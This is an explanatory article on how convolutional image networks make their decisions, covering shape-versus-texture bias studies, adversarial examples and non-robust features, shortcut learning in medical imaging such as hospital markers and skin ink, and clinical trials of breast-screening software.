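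Researchers traced much of the networks' preference for texture to random cropping, a standard way to vary the training photographs. A crop may cover as little as 8% of a photograph, which often cuts off an animal's outline but leaves plenty of fur. Cropping only the centre raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Combining larger random crops with distorted colours, blur, noise and longer training raised it to 62.2%, but top-1 accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

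Hermann and colleagues then fed the images with conflicting cues to trained networks and trained a simple classifier to identify either the shape or the texture from the responses of the last convolutional layer. Guessing would be right 6% of the time. With AlexNet's responses, the classifier identified the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 66%, even though AlexNet itself classifies by texture more often than by shape. With ResNet-50's responses, it identified the shape correctly 66% of the time and the texture 81%. Shape was harder to recover from later layers, so the networks evidently carry a good deal of information about shape and lose some of it just before the output. An experiment that records only outputs could not have revealed this. But a classifier can also find information that the network never uses, so these results don't establish which features the network relies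 on.

In their raw figures, ResNet-50 named the shape in 11.7% of the images and the texture in 48.4%, which gives a shape bias of 19.5%. The shape bias leaves out the remaining 40% of the images, for which the network named neither.

### Removing a cue instead of contradicting it

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, made three criticisms of the way Geirhos and colleagues had set up the conflict:

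- Style transfer copied colours and bits of outline along with the texture, so a network that answered "chair" may have recognised pieces of chairs.
- The texture covered the background as well as the object. CNNs add up evidence from the whole image, so texture had an advantage.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have led them to look for shapes.

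The icons could explain part of people's 95.9%, but not the networks' answers, because the networks saw no icons. The other two criticisms are more serious because they concern what the networks saw.

Burgert and colleagues proposed weakening one cue at a time and measuring how much accuracy a network keeps. They used 800 photographs from 16 categories and tested 20 people on the same images. To disrupt an object's overall shape, they cut each photograph into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the tiles. A 6×6 grid disrupted local shape as well. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. The table shows accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals.

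| Cue weakened | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | ConvNeXtV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shape | 97% | 83% | 94% | 95% |
| Local shape | 76% | 28% | 62% | 65% |
| Texture | 98% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Colour | 100% | 92% | 95% | 97% |

They concluded that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. Modern training, with more varied images and longer schedules, more than doubled the accuracy ResNet-50 kept after the fine shuffling. A transformer trained to match images with captions kept 76% of its accuracy, the same as people. But some other CNNs with modern training, such as EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, kept less than a quarter of theirs.

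The comparison between 80% and 28% is weaker than it looks because the shuffling removed more of the shape than the smoothing removed of the texture. By the researchers' own measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the fine shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. They acknowledge that their methods reduce cues but don't eliminate them, and that shuffling adds false edges between tiles. The comparison between people and networks doesn't have this problem, since both saw the same images. Smoothing the texture reduced people's accuracy by 2% and the basic ResNet-50's by about 20%, so even in this experiment the network depended on texture more than people did.

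Part of the dispute is about what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues count any pattern that is statistically alike throughout a region, so a crowd of bottles is a texture even though each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues mean repetitive patterns and fine surface detail. A 6×6 grid cuts an ordinary input image into tiles about 37 pixels wide. Shuffling the tiles leaves roughly 65% of all 9×9-pixel patches intact, but only about 2% of 33×33 patches. Shuffling would therefore destroy a leopard's ears, and also its spots if they were large enough, and the experiment would count both as losses of local shape.

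Which features a network uses also depends on the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on five collections of medical images and five of aerial or satellite images. The medical networks generally depended most on colour, except on chest X-rays, which have none. The networks for aerial and satellite images depended more on texture than the others did. A hospital therefore can't assume that its network uses the same cues as one trained on everyday photographs.

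### Testing each cue on its own

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise both designs. They argue that Burgert and colleagues did not fully account for low-level texture and still relied on ratios. A ratio can make very different networks look the same. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias, 80%, as one that recognises 80% of shapes and 20% of textures.

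They also object to ignoring most of a network's possible answers. Suppose its three best guesses are rabbit, cat and dog, in that order. If experimenters consider only cats and dogs, they record "cat" even though the network answered "rabbit". On the images that Geirhos and colleagues made, Kim and colleagues found that CNNs named the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21% when they counted all possible labels, but 20% and 30% when they counted only the chosen ones. The shape bias calculated from these averages would be 16% with all labels and 40% with only the chosen ones.

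Many of the images were also hard for people. Participants' agreement about the textures was only 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Kim and colleagues' replacement, REFINED-BIAS, shows each cue separately. It has ten classes that people easily recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise by texture, such as strawberries, with 300 images of each. Agreement rose to 0.80 for texture and 0.98 for shape. The score depends on the rank $r_i$ of the correct class among all the network's possible answers to image $i$:

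$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{r_i}$$

If the correct class comes first, second and fourth for three images, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3, or about 0.58. Each network gets separate scores for shape and texture, which distinguishes networks that are bad at both from those that are good at both. Dividing the texture score by the sum of the two gives a texture preference. For ResNet-50 this was 0.49, almost evenly balanced, compared with 0.77 on the older images. Among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, the more accurate ones tended to be more sensitive to both cues.

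These images are clearer, but they show whether a network can recognise an hourglass from its shape alone, not whether it relies on shape when a photograph also contains texture. The 0.49 also depends on the choice of classes, because less distinctive shapes would have lowered the shape score. Kim and colleagues checked their benchmark partly by confirming that training methods meant to encourage the use of shape raised the shape preference. The check is reasonable, but it assumes that those methods work as intended.

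CNNs with basic ImageNet training rely on small-scale detail, whether one calls it texture or local shape, much more than people do. The stronger claim that CNNs are inherently biased towards texture has not held up, since training the same network on different images can reverse the preference. Some researchers still make that claim, including Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*.

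Relying on texture isn't always a fault. Sawada and colleagues compared a standard network with one modified to favour shape. The modified network was 3.1 percentage points more accurate on sketches but 26.5 points less accurate on dog breeds, many of which differ more in their coats than in their outlines.

Behavioural experiments, which measure what changes a network's answers, have therefore corrected an impression that the deconvnet pictures gave. But these experiments require researchers to think of a cue, define it and alter it without altering anything else. After eight years, researchers still disagree about how to do this even for texture, which everyone can see.

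### Patterns that people cannot see

An adversarial example is an image altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network mislabels it. To make one, an attacker computes how each pixel affects the loss, then changes the pixels to increase the loss, each by at most a few brightness levels out of 255. This method resembles activation maximisation. Many researchers regarded the resulting mistakes as meaningless accidents, caused by the huge number of pixels or by quirks of the training data.

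Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the alterations change features that really do predict the label. Suppose there are two classes, with $y = 1$ for dogs and $y = -1$ for cats. A feature is a function $f$ that gives each image a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robust if this is still true after the most damaging alteration $\delta$ that the attacker is allowed to make:

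$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0, \qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

In an invented example, the shape of an animal's ears has a usefulness of 0.8, and an imperceptible alteration to the image can lower this by 0.1. A faint pattern in the fur has a usefulness of 0.6, but such an alteration can lower it by 1.5, to −0.9, so that the pattern indicates the wrong animal. The fur pattern is therefore useful but non-robust. Ordinary training encourages the network to use both features because both reduce the loss.

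To test whether networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a strange training set:

1. They trained an ordinary network.
2. For each training image, they picked a class at random and altered the image imperceptibly until the network assigned it to that class.
3. They changed the image's label to match. A photograph might still look exactly like a dog but now have the label "cat".
4. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

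The training set looks almost completely mislabelled to a person. A network that learned only from what people can see would do little better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
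| Altered, with every class given another class's label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row comes from a stricter version of the experiment. If every altered dog has the label "cat", a network that relies on visible features will learn to call dogs cats, which would lower its score on real photographs. This matters because the alterations could have added faint traces of visible features. Another researcher, Gabriel Goh, found that such traces could account for a small part of the accuracy with random labels, but they cannot easily explain the stricter version's result.

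Ilyas and colleagues concluded that as long as a network relies on non-robust features, an explanation of it cannot be both faithful and meaningful to people. For instance, the blurring and smoothing that make synthesised images recognisable may remove the patterns the network uses, and a gradient map that looks like noise may be accurate. This conclusion is slightly too pessimistic, because a person can understand that a diagnosis rests on an invisible pattern, and might well want to know that, even if nobody can describe the pattern.

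Networks trained on medical images use such patterns too. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random-label experiment on five kinds of medical image. Networks that learned only from the imperceptible alterations identified tissue types with 59% accuracy (chance is 11%) and pneumonia on chest X-rays with 82% accuracy (chance is 50%).

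They also tried adversarial training, which shows a network altered images during training to discourage it from using non-robust features. They tested both kinds of network on clean images and on images degraded by blur, noise, compression and similar faults.

| | Tissue samples, clean | Tissue samples, degraded | Retinal scans, clean | Retinal scans, degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.6% | 24.9% | 82.9% | 27.7% |
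| Adversarial training | 76.1% | 45.8% | 72.6% | 60.9% |

Someone who compared the networks only on clean images would choose the one that fails badly when image quality drops. The pattern did not hold for degraded pneumonia X-rays, where adversarial training was not the best choice. The images were also only 32 pixels wide, and artificial blur differs from the changes a new scanner causes. Mouton and colleagues let the choice depend on where people will use the network.

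### Real properties or artefacts

A feature that predicts labels on new photographs cannot be pure noise, but it may not be a property of the object either. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner suggests that non-robust features may be artefacts, which arise from the way a system processes its input. Lens flare in a photograph, for example, gives reliable information about where the sun was, but there was no row of glowing discs in the sky. Buckner used to get a migraine aura on a cycle route through a particular German forest, probably because of sunlight flickering through the trees. The aura was a perfect sign of being in that forest on a sunny day, but it was not part of the forest.

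A pattern that people can't see can still be real rather than an artefact. Some birds, for example, have an extra type of colour receptor and can see real contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to people.

The title refers to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet people expect future emeralds to be green. W. V. Quine answered that evolution made people notice the kinds of properties that had helped their ancestors predict things. Buckner points out that this gives no assurance that people will notice the right properties in problems their ancestors never faced, such as how proteins fold. A network might find properties in those problems that are as dependable as green but that no person would ever have picked out.

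Buckner proposes three ways to tell artefacts from real properties. Researchers can classify the features and trace their causes, as they did when they found that strides produce checkerboard patterns. They can check whether very different methods find the same feature. They can also intervene, since a real property should affect other things. For example, if someone sees a migraine aura while looking at a forest, taking migraine medicine would remove the aura without changing the forest.

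The features that Ilyas and colleagues found pass a mild version of the second test. Images altered using one network could train networks of other designs, and the designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples. But all these networks had learned from the same collection of photographs, so they could have picked up the same quirk in it, much as networks can learn marks specific to one hospital.

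### Newer explanations

According to the superposition hypothesis, a network may pack more features into a layer than the layer has units. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that adversarial examples could be a side effect. Features that share units overlap slightly, so activating one also activates the others a little. If 100 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, an attacker who raises each of them by 0.1 raises "cat" by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1. On this account, much of the imperceptible cat pattern comes from how the network stores its features rather than from what cats look like.

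Gorton and Lewis increased superposition in small artificial networks, and the networks became easier to fool. Their evidence from ResNet-18 was only indirect. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the responses of adversarially trained versions more accurately, which suggests less superposition, and in the last group of layers, strong attacks activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images did. They could not change superposition directly in a real network, so they could not measure how much of its vulnerability to attacks superposition causes.

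Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that training a network to resist attacks sometimes increases superposition. If superposition were the main cause of adversarial examples, this training should reduce it. Adversarial training up to doubled the effective number of features in a layer on easy two-class tasks, but reduced it by as much as 60% on ten-class tasks. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. There may be several kinds of adversarial example, as Ilyas and colleagues had allowed. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes those that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which do not use them directly.

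Non-robust features may also cause mistakes without an attack. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. Only the ordinary network was right on 5,002 of them, as expected from its higher accuracy, but only the adversarially trained network was right on another 2,140 (4.3%). Removing the finest detail from these 2,140 photographs corrected the ordinary network's answer in 31.8% of cases. Zhang and colleagues infer that fine patterns had misled it.

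The recovery is weaker evidence than it seems. The ordinary network had got all 2,140 photographs wrong, so no change to them could lower its score, and some were probably borderline cases that it would get right after a small change. Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the photographs from the group and added about as many others, as one would expect of borderline cases.

Zhang and colleagues then transplanted the fine detail from these photographs onto others that both networks had classified correctly. The wrong label transferred with the detail only 0.17% of the time. If the fine detail did mislead the network, it did so only in combination with the rest of its own photograph. In that case, the pattern has no meaning by itself that a person could isolate and name.

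## Can a good test score rest on the wrong features?

In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was teaching a neural network, though not a convolutional one, to steer a Humvee. He drove for a few minutes while a computer recorded the camera's view and his steering, then let the network drive. This went well until the Humvee approached a bridge and swerved, and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel to avoid a crash. He tested the network's responses to many kinds of image and found that it had been using the grass beside the road to judge the road's direction, according to Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* More test drives on grassy roads would not have exposed this, because grass was a good guide there.

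The grass was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but fails where conditions differ. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists other names for the problem, including "Clever Hans behavior", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Anyone who relies on a network because of its test score assumes that the score does not depend on a shortcut.

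### Why a held-out test can miss a shortcut

Developers usually shuffle their images and set some aside for testing. The network isn't trained on the test images, but they come from the same scanners and mix of patients as the training images.

Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable scanner and everyone else with a fixed one. One network detects only which scanner took the image, and predicts pneumonia whenever it was the portable one. Another bases its predictions on the lungs and is right 75% of the time at every hospital.

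| Images | Portable, ill | Portable, healthy | Fixed, ill | Fixed, healthy | Scanner network correct | Lung network correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 80% | 75% |
| Held-out test, same hospital | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 80% | 75% |
| Hospital that assigns scanners at random | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 75% |
| Hospital with the same habits | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 80% | 75% |

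The network that ignores the lungs scores higher on the held-out test. A test set ten times larger would only measure the 80% more precisely. External validation means testing on data from places or times that did not supply the training data. Testing at the third hospital in the table reveals that the scanner network relies on the wrong features, but testing at the fourth does not.

### Pneumonia and the hospital it came from

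Something similar happened with real X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: Mount Sinai, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Indiana. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen ill patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

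A CNN trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from both, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. It did no better on Mount Sinai's or NIH's test images alone, where its AUC was 0.805 and 0.733 respectively. Pooling the two raised the score because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. In nearly three-quarters of the pairs that the AUC compares, the ill patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH, so telling the hospitals apart is enough to rank them correctly. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861, and a CNN could identify the hospital system for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images.

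Zech and colleagues then tested this explanation by building five training sets, varying only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two systems. Each set had 20,000 patients, half from each system, and 5% of them had pneumonia.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, held-out images from both | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
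| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better predictor of the diagnosis, the network's score rose on the held-out images and fell in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so each score in the last column is uncertain by about ±0.09, but all four unbalanced training sets produced the same pattern.

External validation and the altered training sets revealed this problem without anyone looking inside the pneumonia network. Zech and colleagues made class activation maps for a separate network trained to name the hospital. These maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side, but they couldn't show whether the pneumonia network used it. Removing the token would not have solved the problem, since on average 36 of the 49 regions in the map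 were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

Even a network meant for one hospital can learn this kind of shortcut. At Mount Sinai, pneumonia was more common on the wards than in the emergency department, and a CNN could tell with 100% accuracy which of the two a portable X-ray came from. The researchers found out why by looking through the images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed.

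### COVID-19 and the marks on the film

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams took X-rays of infected patients from one source and of uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the sources separated the two groups perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained CNNs in the same way in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), using 408 positive images collected from publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. The networks did very well on held-out images but lost half their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the other collection, even though the Spanish positive and negative images came from the same region.

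After external validation exposed the failure, DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps to look for the cause. They made the maps with a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that label the left or right side, arrows added to published figures, and the edges of the image. As another check, the researchers trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. These networks changed the lungs in ways a radiologist would expect, but they often changed the letters and borders too.

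To confirm that the classifier used the letters, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between one positive and one negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. They also swapped random patches 1,000 times, and almost none of these swaps had as large an effect. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold.

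Looking inside the model helped here. The external test showed that something was wrong, the maps suggested which features were responsible, and the swaps confirmed it. But people could also have found these suspect features by examining the data. When DeGrave and colleagues averaged all the X-rays in each collection, the different letters and borders were visible in the averages.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* checks for shortcuts systematically. It uses networks that each respond to one irrelevant property, such as sharpness, and tests whether that property alone separates positive from negative images. Sharpness and contrast did so in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. The method doesn't require explaining a diagnostic network, but it can only find shortcuts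 that someone has thought to build a detector for.

### Ink on the skin

Dermatologists often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested whether such ink affected a CNN approved as a medical device in Europe. They photographed the same 130 moles and melanomas without ink and with it, then cropped the images to remove the ink.

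| Photographs | Melanomas detected, out of 23 | Harmless moles flagged as melanoma, out of 107 |
|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 |

Since the moles were the same each time, the ink must have caused most of the extra false alarms. Gradient maps also linked the false alarms to the ink, but this was already clear from the photographs. Winkler and colleagues suspected that ink appeared beside melanomas more often than beside harmless moles in the training images. If so, using the ink would have raised the network's score on a held-out test from the same source.

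The cropped images gave better results than the images without ink. Something else around the moles may therefore have misled the network, although cropping also changes how large a mole appears.

This is the clearest evidence among these cases because only the suspected cue changed, although someone had to suspect the ink before designing the experiment.

### Race in X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained CNNs to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally believed was almost impossible to tell from an X-ray. On chest X-rays from hospitals outside the training data, the CNNs' AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99.

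Gichoya and colleagues could not find out how the networks did it. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave at most 0.65. One-ninth of the image usually worked almost as well as the whole image. The networks succeeded even on images filtered to keep only fine detail, which the team's radiologists could no longer recognise as X-rays. The researchers called the saliency maps "non-contributory" because no region consistently mattered. Covering the regions the maps marked lowered the AUC, but not below 0.67.

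They discovered this ability by training networks to predict race directly. External validation of an ordinary diagnostic network would not have revealed it, and external validation of the race-predicting networks showed only that the ability carried over to new hospitals. The result may not extend to every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound videos at other institutions. Their predictions of race were less accurate, did not carry over well, and seemed to come from other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

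A network that can learn to predict race does not necessarily use race when it diagnoses disease. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) makes the same distinction for scanners and hospitals. To show that a network relies on a cue, researchers should alter the cue, break its link with the label, or compare the same tissue under different conditions. Gichoya and colleagues wrote that models "appear to make use of" their ability to recognise race. This claim goes further than their experiments, which did not test diagnoses. Other studies had found that some diagnostic networks make more errors for Black patients, but such a gap can have several causes.

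The method that worked for ink cannot be used for race, because nobody can X-ray the same patient as a member of another race. Gichoya and colleagues recommend comparing a network's performance across racial groups, sexes and ages. This comparison would show which patients the errors affect. It requires records of patients' race but no explanation of the network.

### Can explanations reveal a shortcut nobody suspects?

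Saliency maps did not give the first sign of trouble in any of these four studies. The researchers also had some idea of what to look for. DeGrave and colleagues, for instance, knew of the earlier pneumonia study and its warning about side markers. An engineer who receives a finished network may not know what to look for.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) deliberately created this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knees and identify dog breeds. In some training sets, every image of one class contained a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the tag, pattern or blur to other images made it switch its answer to that class more than 85% of the time. A sound network switched less than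 10% of the time.

On tagged hand X-rays, four kinds of saliency map from the faulty network scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag, where 1 means identical. But maps from the sound network, which ignored the tag, scored between 0.46 and 0.61. A map that highlights a tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it, and DeGrave and colleagues were right to check by swapping the letters. Guided backpropagation scored highest for both networks, as expected of a method that partly copies the image. None of the methods reliably revealed a network's dependence on blur.

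The maps could not highlight the tag on images that lacked it, so an engineer has to examine an image that contains the shortcut. A common shortcut will appear in many of a hospital's own images, so finding such an image is easier than recognising the feature as a shortcut.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use. The researchers warned some participants about possible irrelevant signals. The table gives the median answers, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

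| What participants saw | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores tended to reject the faulty network. A concept score measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user supplies, such as the tag, so users can test a suspicion they already have. Without a warning, people who saw saliency maps still rated the faulty network a point lower than the sound one, while people who saw only predictions rated them the same, so "ineffective" is a little too harsh. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also argues that some post-hoc explanations may detect unknown shortcuts.

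A more recent approach uses a language model to judge which features are suspect. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) applies it to a network that detects a collapsed lung. Doctors treat this condition by inserting a chest drain, so a network can learn to recognise the drain instead. The researchers use a sparse autoencoder to separate the network's responses into 12,288 features and keep the 120 that best distinguish the two diagnoses. A language model then rates how likely each feature is to be irrelevant to the disease. In one version, its instructions don't mention drains. Nobody has to name the shortcut in advance, but the autoencoder must isolate it and the language model must recognise it.

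### Wider testing without explanations

Defenders of relying on performance can reply that these cases support better testing. Developers can collect more varied data, test at several hospitals and monitor models after release. The pneumonia study supports them, because nobody had to know which pixels revealed the hospital to find the problem or reduce it. External validation exposed the inflated score, and the gap between held-out and external performance almost disappeared when both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia in the training data.

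More data helps only if it breaks the link between the shortcut and the diagnosis. Adding ten thousand positive X-rays from one hospital and ten thousand negative ones from another would leave the link intact. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* also warns that more data does not necessarily help. DeGrave and Janizek advised that every institution in a study supply both positive and negative cases, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

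A more basic weakness of external validation is that some shortcuts also work at other hospitals. Hospitals everywhere treat collapsed lungs with chest drains. Zech and colleagues pointed out that a network that detects drains might pass tests at many sites, then fail in an emergency department, where patients have not yet been treated. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients were positioned differently in positive and negative images in both of their collections, so even the performance that remained on the external test may have depended partly on positioning. They concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the remaining performance came from shortcuts.

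Testers can catch the drain shortcut by scoring patients without drains separately. They can do this without a saliency map, but they need to know how doctors treat a collapsed lung. Testers who can name the cue they suspect can usually design a better test than measuring the average score at another hospital.

Monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a network to detect COVID-19 on X-rays from one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the original data and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution that extended almost a year later. The two periods overlapped, so time may not have caused the drop. The researchers tried retraining the network, fine-tuning it, restricting its weights and dividing the original data 200 different ways. A falling score gives a hospital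 reason to investigate, but it doesn't show whether the network is being used on a new kind of patient or has lost a shortcut it depended on. Monitoring also requires correct diagnoses to compare with the network's answers, and these are scarcest for patients the network has cleared. The network may already have harmed some patients by the time a hospital notices a drop.

### Larger models and the same shortcuts

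Pathology is a good field for testing whether training on far more images prevents such problems, because researchers have built many foundation models for it. These large networks, often transformers, learn from huge collections of tissue images before someone adapts them to a particular task. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, which leaves recognizable patterns in the images.

*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that all ten such models it examined strongly represented the hospital an image came from. For nine of the ten, a classifier could identify the hospital from the model's responses with 93% to 99% accuracy, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025). The models' mistakes about cancer type suggest that they also used this information, which its presence alone would not show. They tended to confuse an image with images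 of other cancers from the same hospital.

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also describes a later evaluation of 20 models, in which those trained on more data tended to be more robust (a correlation of 0.69), but none was fully robust. Standardising stain colours and correcting the models' internal responses, even in combination, did not eliminate the loss of accuracy between hospitals.

Ordinary photographs also contain invisible shortcuts. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the traces left by cameras and JPEG compression. In one experiment, they recompressed the ImageNet photographs with 22 settings, varied how closely each class was tied to one setting, and trained a ResNet-50 on each version. As the link became stronger, accuracy rose on test images compressed in the same way as the training images, but a strong link lowered accuracy on the original test images.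 A saliency map would probably not have revealed this shortcut, since compression affects the whole image.

Such links also exist without any manipulation. Photographs of football, for example, tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet, has a slightly stronger link between compression and category than the standard version. Networks trained on it were more sensitive to these traces, but the training methods differed a little, so the controlled experiment is better evidence.

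Stojnić and colleagues also found remedies that do not require explaining the network. Randomly blurring training images, changing their colours and converting some to greyscale made a ResNet-50 much less sensitive to traces left by image processing and cameras. When they adjusted trained models to ignore JPEG settings, the models also became less sensitive to other traces. A remedy aimed at a known shortcut may therefore remove related ones that nobody has identified.

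In pathology, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that further training made every model tested more robust to differences between hospitals. Scores on a robustness index rose by 0.05 to 0.37, and the models kept most of their ability to distinguish tissue types. The developers had to know that stains and scanners were the problem, but not how the models represented them. Removing differences between hospitals can also remove real information. If one hospital treats more advanced cancers, its slides will differ partly because of the disease.

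## How opaque networks and their explanations perform in clinical use

The physician Eric Topol argues in Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine* that doctors have every reason to use a network validated in prospective trials, even if they have no idea why it works. A prospective study tests the network on patients as they arrive, whereas most of the experiments described so far used old images. Breast screening now has several such studies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy.

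Researchers have mostly used smaller experiments to study whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions. In these experiments, clinicians read images with and without an explanation of the network's answer.

### Breast screening

In many European programmes, two radiologists independently read every mammogram, although the great majority show no cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or reading supported by Transpara, a commercial product. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes Transpara as based on a CNN. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

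| | With Transpara | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first row comes from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The other rows are the trial's final results, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*.

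Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. They matter because a network could raise the detection rate by finding many slow tumours that would never have harmed anyone, yet miss the fast ones. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with Transpara, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the standard the researchers had set beforehand, which was to rule out an increase of more than 20%, but it is also compatible with no improvement.

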